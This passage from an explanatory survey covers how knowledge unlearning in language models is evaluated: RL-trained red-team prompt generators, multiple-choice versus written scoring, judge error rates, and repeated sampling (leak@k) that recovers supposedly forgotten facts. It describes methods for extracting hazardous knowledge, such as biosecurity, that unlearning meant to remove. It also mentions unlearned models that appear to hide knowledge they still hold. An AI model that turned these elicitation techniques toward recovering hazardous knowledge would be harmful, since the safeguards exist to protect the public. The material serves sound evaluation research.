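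GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a text in the forget set could help answer. This left 161 of the 200 prompts, but only 105 of the 1,000. Ko and colleagues attribute the heavier loss to the biology texts, which contain a lot of harmless material. The test therefore can't detect when a model loses harmless knowledge that the forget set also covers. For example, if a forget text explains what a vaccine is, the filter removes the question "What is a vaccine?"

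These keyword prompts are still a fixed set, because the unlearned model's answers had no influence on them.

### A generator trained on the model's failures

For the wider search, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. They trained a generator, Llama-2 7B, in a loop:

1. The generator receives a seed prompt, either a keyword prompt or a question based on the retain set, and writes a new prompt.
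2. The unlearned model answers the new prompt.
3. GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, grades the prompt and the answer together.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make prompts with high rewards more likely.

The judge's score is 0 if the prompt is invalid and 10 if the prompt is valid but the answer is gibberish. Other answers to valid prompts score from 0 to 9, with higher scores for worse answers. The full reward is:

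reward = judge's score + a × wording novelty + b × meaning novelty − c × distance from the reference policy + d × entropy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model under training, which here is the generator. The terms do different jobs:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 1 | Favours valid prompts that get bad answers |
| Wording novelty | 1 | Penalises word sequences that appear in earlier prompts |
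| Meaning novelty | 1 | Penalises prompts whose embeddings are close to those of earlier prompts |
| Distance from the reference policy | 0.001 | Discourages the generator from drifting far from a fixed reference model |
| Entropy | 0.001 | Keeps the generator from settling on a few prompts |

Both novelty terms come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which used them to vary prompts that provoke bad behaviour. The wording term is negative Self-BLEU, calculated by comparing each prompt with all earlier ones. The distance term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the generator and the reference model give every prompt the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The distance term helps keep the prompts readable. Entropy is calculated here over all the prompts the generator could write.

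The judge's score has the most influence on the generator's total. Suppose the generator has already found that the Korvath model can't discuss anchors and asks another question about them. The answer is gibberish, so the judge scores it 10. The question loses 0.9 because its wording is similar to earlier questions and 0.9 because its meaning is, which leaves 8.2. A question about bread ovens loses only 0.3 for similarity, but its answer is poor but readable and scores 7, which leaves 6.7. The generator still gets a higher total by asking about anchors again.

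Repetition was also a problem in practice. Ko and colleagues saved every prompt that scored 10 with the judge, applied the same filter as before and removed near-duplicates. They then chose a subset with a Vendi score comparable to that of the keyword prompts. For RMU, filtering reduced the 1,627 saved prompts to 359, and removing similar prompts left 75. The other methods ended up with 300 or 350 each.

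### What the results measure

The table gives each method's average grade before and after unlearning, and the share of answers after unlearning that got the lowest grade, 1 out of 10. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget-set prompts.

| Method | Keyword prompts: average grade | Lowest grade | Search prompts: average grade | Lowest grade |
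|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent with KL regularization | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% |
| NPO with training on retained text | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% |

Ko and colleagues highlight the highest failure rate in each set of questions, 75.2% and 98.7%. The first is for 161 questions that they chose for their closeness to harmful subjects, not because the model had failed them. The second is for 75 questions that had already drawn a top-scoring failure from the same model, which failed 74 of them again. Neither rate measures how often an unlearned model fails ordinary questions. The second rate was almost certain to be high, so the more useful findings are that the search could find dozens of such questions and that the original model answered them well.

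The original model's answers to the search prompts got lower grades for the other three methods, averaging about 6. Ko and colleagues describe filters for the first and fourth properties but not for the second, so some of these prompts may not reveal real losses. For example, one is a question about what makes the model feel most alive, which hardly tests knowledge.

In many of the failures, the models seem unable to write an answer, though they may still retain the facts. When Ko and colleagues asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model trained with gradient ascent and KL regularization repeated the word "here". Its answers to the search prompts averaged 1.04 out of 5 for fluency. LLMU's answers were more fluent, at 2.69, but averaged only 1.07 for relevance, as one might expect from a method that trains on irrelevant answers.

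As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice tests failed to detect much of the damage. LLMU lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, only from 53.5% to 51.2%. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written answers, it lowered the score from 6.7 to 5.1. A standard test with written answers would therefore have revealed some of the damage from LLMU, but not the damage from RMU, which lowered the score only from 7.3 to 7.0.

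### What feedback adds and what it costs

Adaptive prompts can reveal damage that a fixed set barely shows. In the LLMU run, the model seemed almost unharmed after 600 steps when tested on the keyword prompts, with an average grade of 7.0. But the search found prompts on which the same model averaged 1.3.

But the search was much worse at showing how far the damage had spread. Between steps 600 and 740, the average grade fell from 7.0 to 3.4 on keyword prompts, while on search prompts it fell only from 1.3 to 1.1. A search that keeps only failures gives similar results whether failures are common or rare, as long as it can find enough of them.

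For the same reason, adaptive prompts can't provide a failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this problem for attacks on AI systems. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, which has a meaning only for a specified distribution of prompts and a specified definition of success. Comparing rates that measure different things is, in their example, like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In an adaptive search, the distribution of prompts changes as the generator learns, and the final selection changes it again. (Estimating rare failures among a very large number of ordinary prompts is a separate problem.)

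Ko and colleagues tested RMU and NPO with different prompts, original models and forget sets, so we can't conclude from 98.7% and 82.3% that RMU does more damage than NPO. The search also stayed mostly on viruses, vaccines and related research for RMU, while for the other methods it reached cooking, entertainment and folklore. Some of this difference may come from the seed prompts, since the other methods' seeds included questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

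Other evidence suggests that unlearning methods fail on different prompts. In Thaker and colleagues' test, adding a term from the forget set to exam questions badly hurt RMU. Hu and colleagues found that the other methods they tested, on other datasets, were fairly robust to such insertions. Prompts chosen using one model's answers may therefore miss another model's worst failures. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator could combine the prompts found for every model and test each model on all of them, as long as the models share a forget set.

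Adaptive prompts also depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly marks down short answers, the error affects a fixed prompt set only as often as short answers occur. But a generator trained on the judge's scores can learn to ask questions with short answers, which spreads the error through the prompt set. Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the reward, the filter and the final grades, so a mistake at one stage could easily go uncaught at the others.

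They did check the final grades with two other OpenAI models, using a version of LLMU that updates all the weights. The three judges gave the lowest grade to 61%, 59% and 58% of the answers to search prompts, so these failures probably aren't quirks of one judge. But this check can't reveal failures that the search never pursued because GPT-4o mini gave them a low reward. Judges also don't always agree this closely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harmful answers on the same outputs, and in one comparison the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

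### Repairing the holes

The prompts from a search could also help a developer repair the model. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the failures they had found, using two methods. The first trained the model directly on answers to these prompts, and the second pulled its predictions towards the original model's. Both repaired most of the known failures, but harmful answers returned for 10% of the forget set with the first method and 90% with the second.

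They then added 600 search prompts and 100 keyword prompts to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. They did this three times, running a new search after each round. The models gave no harmful answers, but each new search found prompts that got the lowest grade 87% to 95% of the time. Ko and colleagues conclude that new weaknesses appear as old ones are fixed.

That may be true, but the new searches are weak evidence for it because they again kept only failures. On the keyword prompts, the share of lowest grades was 8.1% after the first round, 65.2% after the second and 27.6% after the third, with no clear trend. Some of this variation could be chance. When Ko and colleagues ran the full-weight version of LLMU with three random seeds, the average grade on keyword prompts was 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1.

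A better retain set can still help. Peleg and colleagues combined gradient ascent with training on retained text. With their own data, which included questions with the same words and forms as the forget set, the model scored 45.2% across all the retain questions, compared with 23.8% with the earlier benchmark's data and 51.1% for the original model. They kept the training questions separate from the test questions. A developer who trains on adaptive prompts likewise needs new prompts to test the repair.

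### Fixed sets for comparing models

To compare unlearning methods, an evaluator needs to ask every model the same questions. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a set of 352,961 questions for this purpose in *RippleBench*. They identified the topic of each WMDP biosecurity question, found up to 1,000 of the Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write five multiple-choice questions about each article. They then plotted each model's accuracy against the article's distance from the topic.

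Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, and with all eight the model lost the most accuracy near the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance for some methods but stayed low at every distance for others, including gradient ascent with training on retained text. Every model answered the same questions, so these differences come from the methods, not the choice of prompts. They also report that each method's accuracy curve is nearly the same on different models, though they repeated the test with only two of the eight methods.

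Distance is only a rough guide to which knowledge the model should keep. The article closest to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name. Other close articles cover subjects that a developer may want the model to forget, so losing that knowledge isn't necessarily accidental. Ko and colleagues' check against the forget set would help to distinguish intended losses from accidental ones.

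A fixed set of prompts can also reveal severe damage if its author has a good idea where to look. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. They wrote harmless tasks that used general patterns from the harmful answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, and people checked every prompt. After unlearning with RMU, the quality of one model's answers fell by more than 79%, although its scores on standard tests dropped only modestly.

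An evaluator can use an adaptive search to find subjects to test. If the search shows that the Korvath model does poorly on questions about anchors and harbours, she can have a generator without access to the model's answers write a few hundred ordinary questions on both subjects. She then gives these questions to the original and unlearned models. The difference between their failure rates is an estimate of how much the unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of anchors and harbours.

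## Deciding whether an answer reveals the knowledge

LUCID has 69,609 news questions, too many for people to read every answer, so evaluators need an automatic way to decide which answers reveal the knowledge. The choice of method matters because two methods can disagree completely about the same answer.

Suppose the reference answer for the Korvath model is "Tamm made the bell from melted ship anchors". The table lists five common scoring methods, each with an answer that it scores incorrectly.

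| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | An answer it scores wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | The correct letter and the letter the model picks | Right or wrong | The model picks "ship anchors" because the other options are wax, rope and bread. This counts as a leak. |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | The reply and the reference answer | A score from 0 to 1 | "Tamm made the bell from melted church silver" scores 0.75. |
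| Entailment | The reply and the reference answer | Entailed, contradicted or neutral | "Tamm melted down ship anchors, church silver, coins and cannons." This list of guesses counts as a leak. |
| Fill-in-the-blank probability | A sentence with a gap and the words that belong in it | A probability | The model would write "the fleet's old anchors", so it gives "ship anchors" a low probability and seems to have forgotten. |
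| Language-model judge | The question, the reference answer, the reply and written instructions | Yes or no, or a grade | "I can't tell you how Tamm turned the fleet's anchors into a bell." A careless judge marks this as a refusal. |

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. One common version divides that sequence's length by the number of words in the reference answer. The reply about church silver shares six of the eight words, so it scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. "It was the iron that once held the fleet at its moorings" reveals the secret but shares only the word "the", so it scores 0.125. Shortening the reference answer to "ship anchors" would lower the wrong reply's score to 0, but the reply that reveals the secret would also score 0.

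Entailment depends less on wording. It uses a language-inference model, trained to decide whether one text implies another. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a leak if someone reading it would typically infer that the reference answer is most likely true. This is all or nothing, so a reply that gives four of the five steps in a procedure may score 0. A judge can give partial credit. Reisizadeh and colleagues ask their judge for a yes or no on TOFU, but for a grade from 1 to 3 on WMDP, because an answer there can reveal only part of the knowledge.

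Incoherent answers can also leak knowledge. One question, based on MUSE's news articles, asks which number will replace a Polish bus route. One reply from an unlearned model starts with the correct number, 669, and continues with an unrelated remark about a national newspaper. A judge that dismisses incoherent text would miss this leak.

### What a multiple-choice score can hide

Evaluators calculate multiple-choice accuracy in two ways. The usual method for WMDP compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if the model would never have written any of them. The other method lets the model write a reply and checks whether the reply contains the correct letter.

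The first method can give nearly the same score to models that unlearning has changed in very different ways. Fan and colleagues report accuracies of 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU on WMDP's biosecurity questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the NPO model gave all four answer letters nearly the same low score, and its top-ranked tokens were meaningless. The RMU model still ranked the letters among its likely tokens, but in a different order. When asked to write out an answer to one question, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model produced a string of ordinary words that made no sense.

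With the second method, a model can score low just by not answering, so Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also calculated accuracy on only the questions the model answered. The table below shows their results for Llama 3 8B on the biosecurity questions. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions | Share answered |
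|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% | about 5% |
| RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | about 36% |

LLMU seems to have forgotten more than RMU if every question counts, but much less if only answered questions count. Its score of 3.0% on all questions should make an evaluator suspicious, since a model that had simply forgotten the subject would get about a quarter of them right by guessing. Its score of 59.4% on answered questions comes from only about 65 questions, which may have been unusually easy. Doshi and Stickland tested whether the models' answers were random and concluded that they weren't.

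One solution is to make the model choose an option. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the ordinary replies of a model that handles images to 120 multiple-choice questions with its replies when told to output exactly one letter, so that declining to answer can't lower the second score. The test also puts each option in each of the four positions, in case the model favours a particular letter, and records how often the model ranks the correct option last. A model that had forgotten the answers would do this about 25% of the time, so one that did it 60% of the time would still be recognising the correct option.

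When a test forces a model to choose among options, the options can help it answer correctly even if it lacks the knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 172 of the questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For 39 of these, it still picked the correct option in every order when the prompt left out the question.

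The cybersecurity questions may have the same weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* examines whether an attack on the unlearned model raised its accuracy on each of 28 questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven. The sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge was good guessing.

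Having the model write its answer in words removes only part of the problem. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) scores written answers instead of letter probabilities and claims that this "completely eliminates" instability from reordering the options, but their order in the prompt could still affect what the model writes. The options also contain the same clues.

### Twelve methods scored in two ways

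Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring across twelve unlearning methods. They used each method to unlearn biosecurity from Llama 3 8B, and measured forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy and by the entailment of written answers. The methods fall into three families: those that push the model's output away from the original model's (such as NPO), those that disrupt its activations (such as RMU), and those that train it to decline (such as DPO).

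They also tested general ability with both multiple-choice and written tests. The multiple-choice tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The written tests were IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

The NPO family generally did best on both measures of forgetting. The methods that train a model to decline did worst on multiple choice, which Fan and colleagues give as a main reason for their limited popularity. Their poor scores make sense, because a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" may still give the correct letter the highest probability. On written answers, the results for these methods varied much more, and DPO did best among them.

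The order changed when Fan and colleagues considered forgetting and general ability together. The RMU family came first, methods that train a model to decline came second, and the NPO family came last. NPO and RMU can have the same multiple-choice accuracy but very different entailment scores. Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's result on written answers to severe damage to the model's ability to write. A model that writes gibberish gets an excellent entailment score because gibberish doesn't entail anything.

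DPO compared better on the tests of general ability that require written answers. It stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K, but had no clear advantage over the NPO family on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice exams fail to show how much NPO damages a model. Their own results only partly support this, since they report an MMLU score of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU. That gap shows that something was wrong with the NPO model, but it doesn't show that the model had trouble writing a sentence.

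The written answers in this study are also only partly open-ended, because the prompts include the four options and two examples of the required format, such as "C. tiger", to keep the model's replies within those options. Fan and colleagues do this to make the entailment score more reliable, but it means that the test measures whether a model can write out its choice, and the model can still choose by elimination. A person looking for hazardous knowledge wouldn't have four options to start from. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on automatic measures and that human evaluation would add to them.

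### Offering "I don't know"

A model that scores 28% on four-option questions might be guessing, or it might be unable to answer at all. An evaluator can add a fifth option, "I don't know", as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) does, to see what the model does when it doesn't have to guess. For example, the original Korvath model might choose this option 12% of the time and the unlearned one 94%.

The unlearned model's wrong answers on the four-option test would then not mean that it had learned something false, since it nearly always declines to answer when given that option. But the result wouldn't show whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, only hidden it, or damaged the model. Fan and colleagues found that their NPO model gave A, B, C and D almost the same score. In such a model, a slight preference for the letter E would be enough to produce a figure like 94%.

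The extra option can also change how an ordinary model answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions that such models usually answered well lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, so the models weren't simply expressing doubt. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions, which is reassuring for the fifth-option test, though these models hadn't undergone unlearning.

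As easy controls, the evaluator can move the "I don't know" option to other positions, or replace it with an irrelevant phrase and see whether the model still picks that option. *Unlearners Can Lie* varies the wording and layout of the prompt in six ways, one of which strongly reminds the model to choose "I don't know" if it isn't confident. The evaluator should also ask questions from the retain set. If the Korvath model answers "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France, its answer about the anchors is very weak evidence of what it has forgotten.

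The most informative control is to ask the same questions with and without the fifth option, which lets the model decline to answer. The unlearned Korvath model declines 94% of the time when it can. Suppose it picks the correct option 60% of the time when it has to choose among the other four. If the options contain no clues, the model must still contain knowledge that it doesn't reveal when it can decline. A forced-choice score of 28% would give no such evidence because it is close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the model could still reveal the fact in response to another form of question.

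### Taking the options away

If the answer options contain clues, an evaluator can remove the options from the prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, scored models on WMDP's biosecurity questions in both multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank form. In this kind of fill-in-the-blank test, the model doesn't see the options. The scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a completion of the text, so accuracy can still be compared with chance.

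O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data instead of using unlearning. These models are especially useful for checking a scoring method because they never learned most of the target knowledge. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8% to 9% of the data. Some relevant text probably got through, but these models are much closer to a model retrained without the hazardous data than the comparison models usually available for hazard tests are.

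The form of the test can change which safeguard appears to work better. In one comparison, circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a model's activations when the target subject comes up, did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. Filtering did slightly better on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the filtered models scored at about chance.

Elimination could explain this difference. A filtered model hasn't read much about the subject, but it can still reason normally, so it can rule out implausible options. Circuit breaking may disrupt the model as soon as it reads the question, which would prevent it from doing the same. If so, the multiple-choice test makes the filtered model appear to know more about the subject than it does.

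O'Brien and colleagues found more evidence by attacking the models' activations. They used 32 questions to find a single change that led to correct answers, then applied it to other questions. It was surprisingly effective on multiple choice but didn't work on fill-in-the-blank questions. If the change had brought back missing facts, it should have helped with both. They speculate that the model had instead learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This seems likely, particularly since Feng and colleagues found that training on questions about some invented authors improved accuracy on questions about other invented authors. But neither result identifies the tricks. A more direct test would be to give the attacked model the options without the questions, as with Gemma.

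Fill-in-the-blank scoring doesn't remove every clue to the right answer. A model with no knowledge of Korvath will still give "ship anchors" a higher probability than "bread" after "Ilse Tamm cast the bell from melted", so the alternatives have to be plausible, such as church silver, old cannons and copper roofing. Options such as "All of the above" make no sense in this format, so someone has to remove or rewrite the questions that use them. The score also depends on exact wording, and a model that knows the fact may give a higher probability to a different phrasing of it.

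### Harmful answers and leaks

A language-model judge can assess a reply of any form, but the evaluator has to tell it what to look for. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used an early judge of this kind to look for harmful answers in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*. They gave GPT-4 three labelled examples of each of seven types of reply, 21 in all, then asked it to classify the unlearned model's answers.

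Three types of answer count as harmful: detailed help with the request, detailed help with some other harmful request, and random text that contains sensitive words. The four harmless types are a blank reply, random text without sensitive words, an irrelevant but innocent remark, and a refusal.

This is a sensible set of rules for a developer who wants to stop a model from producing harmful text, which was Liu and colleagues' aim. It doesn't measure whether the model still has the target knowledge, because the judge doesn't compare the reply with a correct answer. The two standards disagree about several kinds of reply:

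| Reply to a question about the target knowledge | By the harm rules | By a leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and correct instructions | Harmful | Leak |
| Detailed but entirely wrong instructions | Harmful | No leak |
| Random text with offensive words | Harmful | No leak |
| A refusal that mentions the key fact | Probably harmless | Leak |
| Gibberish without sensitive words | Harmless | No leak, but a sign of damage |

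The last row had a large effect on Liu and colleagues' results. On 100 harmful prompts, the original Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies 57% of the time. Gradient ascent reduced this to 2% and their own method to 3%, but gradient ascent ruined the model's writing. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. Perplexity was about 16 for the original model's replies, 27 for their method's and over 1,000 for gradient ascent's. They report it next to the harm rate, which alone would have ranked gradient ascent first.

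For a hazard test, it is better to ask the judge separately whether the reply reveals the target fact, whether it is harmful in some other way, and whether it makes sense. The evaluator can then count a polite reply that contains the target fact as a leak, and an angry reply that contains nothing useful as a different kind of failure.

### When most flags are false

Even a good judge makes mistakes, which matter more when leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of the Korvath model's 10,000 answers are leaks. The judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean answers.

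| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean answers | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged answers, or about 8%, are real leaks. If the evaluator counts every flag as a leak, she will report a leak rate of 1.09% when the true rate is 0.1%.

The flags are also almost useless for comparing models at this leak rate. A model with no leaks would still get about 100 flags. Even if the judge's mistakes are independent, that number would typically vary by about 10 from one test to the next, so the difference between 100 and 109 could easily be due to chance.

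If she knows the judge's error rates, she can correct the total:

estimated leak rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.0109 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.001, which is correct. But she has to know the false-flag rate very precisely. If she believes it is 0.9%, she gets about 21 leaks instead of 10, and if she believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is below zero. To measure the rate, she might have the judge score 500 answers she knows are clean. If it flags five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which is much too wide.

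Error rates may also differ between the models being tested. The entailment model in Jiang and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books probably flagged some broken answers as leaks, and a false-flag rate measured on fluent answers wouldn't apply to a model that produces broken ones.

Having people read the flagged answers is more reliable. At a minute each, 109 answers take less than two hours, and a careful reader should end up with the nine real leaks. The judge then just narrows down the reading, so it makes sense to set it to flag more answers. If a more lenient threshold caught 99% of leaks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, the reader would have about 510 answers to check, which is a long day's work, but would probably find all ten leaks.

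Reading the answers that the judge almost flagged is a much more efficient way to find the missing leak than reading a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 500 from the 9,891 would include the leak about 5% of the time.

A second judge can also help. If two judges have the error rates in the table and make their mistakes independently, they will flag 99% of the leaks between them, and a person will have about 209 answers to read if she checks everything that either judge flags. If the evaluator counts only answers that both judges flag, she can expect about eight leaks and one false flag. But two language models may well misread the same indirect answer, so the real benefit is probably smaller, and their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Combining different kinds of judge, such as a word search and a language model, would help.

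The evaluator also needs to know how many leaks the judge misses. She can test the judge on the original model's correct answers, which are known leaks, but most of them will be clear and direct. An unlearned model may bury "ship anchors" in a paragraph of nonsense or refer only to the iron that held the fleet. A judge that catches 98% of the original model's answers could miss many leaks like these, so the evaluator should also test it on some indirect and garbled examples she writes herself.

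The human readers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge scored it, since either could influence their decision. Anyone with the encyclopedia entry can assess answers about Korvath, but biosecurity answers need a specialist, who can notice when a clumsy, half-finished answer contains the one detail that matters.

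## Sampling many answers to the same prompt

Even careful judging misses a revealing answer if the test never collects it. Most unlearning tests collect only the greedy answer to each prompt, but chat services usually sample answers at random, and a user who gets an unhelpful answer can ask again.

### How greedy decoding hides a leak

In the Korvath example, the model's greedy answer was "church silver". Suppose that after "Tamm melted down", the model gives "church" a probability of 95% and "ship" 5%. Unlearning has made "ship" unlikely but may have changed little about what follows it, so after "ship" the model may still give "anchors" a probability of 98%. Greedy decoding always takes "church" and never produces the unlearned answer, "ship anchors", but about 5% of sampled answers would contain it.

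Reisizadeh and colleagues found this pattern in a model that had unlearned MUSE's news articles. They asked it 500 times what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The correct answer was £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 an average probability of about 18%, but later parts of the price got 64% and then 86%. These averages seem to come from only two answers that leaked the price. Any model would also become more confident as it wrote more of the price, since "50" is an obvious way to finish "£45.".

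Two settings control how random the sampling is. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

Low temperature or top-p settings can hide the same leaks that greedy decoding hides. With top-p at 0.9, the probability of "church" alone passes the threshold, so the evaluator could draw a million answers without seeing "ship". With top-p at 1 but temperature at 0.2, "ship" would come up about once in 2.5 million answers. Unless the service locks these settings for its users, she should include a test with both at 1.

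### Scoring the whole range of answers

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, were the first to evaluate unlearning over a model's whole distribution of answers. They drew 1,024 answers to each prompt, scored each one for leakage, and calculated an upper bound on the chance that the next answer would leak information.

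For a yes-or-no score, they use a standard confidence bound for proportions. If none of the 1,024 answers leaks, the evaluator can be 99% confident that the leak probability is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/1024), or 0.45%. For a graded score such as word overlap, their more general bound adds about 4.7 percentage points to the observed share of answers above a chosen score. With that bound, the same 1,024 clean answers would only limit the leak probability to 4.7%, so a yes-or-no judge is much more useful when leaks are rare.

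They tried this on "Who's Harry Potter", the Llama-2 model that was meant to forget the books, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. But for 38% of the questions, the upper bound was above 10%, which means that roughly 8% or more of the 1,024 answers contained the keyword. Leaks were perhaps easy to find in this model, since Lynch and colleagues had already used trivia questions to show that it remembered a lot.

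To reduce such leaks, Scholten and colleagues added an entropy penalty to NPO, which makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied. They also switched the model to greedy decoding whenever it was confident, but anyone with the weights can undo this by changing the decoding settings. Qian and colleagues have since adopted sampling as one of their tests of whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered.

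Simply averaging over the sampled answers can hide what sampling reveals. Reisizadeh and colleagues gave an NPO model 400 TOFU questions about authors it should have forgotten. It leaked on 19% of them with greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers leaked, which looks like almost no change. But on the questions that had seemed safe, 10.7% of sampled answers leaked, while on the others the rate fell from 100% to 62.4%. The two shifts nearly cancelled out:

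0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624 ≈ 0.205

### Leak@k and how to estimate it

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure what happens when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers to a prompt. With a yes-or-no judge, it is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. If p is the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer leaks, then:

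leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the anchors, p is 0.05, so ten answers give a 40% chance of at least one leak.

The evaluator doesn't know p. She draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c leaks. She then considers every possible way of choosing k answers from the n. There are C(n, k) ways to choose them, and C(n − c, k) of those contain no leak, so the share with at least one leak is:

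estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 2 of 200 answers mention the anchors and k is 10. The share of 10-answer samples with no leak simplifies to (190 × 189) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.902. The estimate is therefore 0.098, nearly ten times the single-answer rate of 0.01.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any k answers that she picks without looking at their scores are k independent draws from the model, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula averages this over every possible choice, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Replacing p with c/n in the first formula tends to give an estimate that is too low. The difference is small at k = 10, where the first formula gives 0.096, but at k = 128 it gives 0.72 instead of 0.87.

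The estimate can still be far off for a single prompt. The table shows its value for different numbers of leaks among 200 answers.

| Leaks | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.409 | 1.000 |

With 200 sampled answers, a single leak raises the estimate of leak@128 from 0 to 0.64. If the true leak rate is 1%, there is a 13% chance that all 200 answers will be clean and the evaluator will report 0, when the correct value is 0.72. A zero for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model would not leak in further samples, because 200 clean answers are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of up to 1.5%, which would make leak@128 about 0.85.

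An average over hundreds of prompts is much steadier. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the whole measurement 25 times on TOFU, the standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. They label the model as one trained with their own method, but the averages match those of a weaker method. Drawing exactly k answers and recording the highest score is also unbiased, but the result varies more because it uses only one of the many possible sets of k answers.

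With graded scores, the estimate is the highest score in each possible set of k answers, averaged over all the sets. If three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and k is 2, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so the estimate is 0.7.

The formula comes from tests of programming ability, where it estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a program works. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to OpenAI's paper on its Codex model and stresses that the attempts must be independent samples for the same prompt. An evaluator who asks about the anchors once in each of 200 wordings therefore can't use the formula as if the results were 200 answers to one prompt.

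### Results on TOFU and MUSE

The study covered TOFU with a small Llama 3.2 model, MUSE's news articles with Llama-2 7B, and WMDP's biosecurity questions with Zephyr-7B. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated leak@k for values of k from 1 to 128. They tried temperatures and top-p values of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, as well as greedy decoding. Generating the 80,000 answers for TOFU took ten minutes, and scoring them took half an hour.

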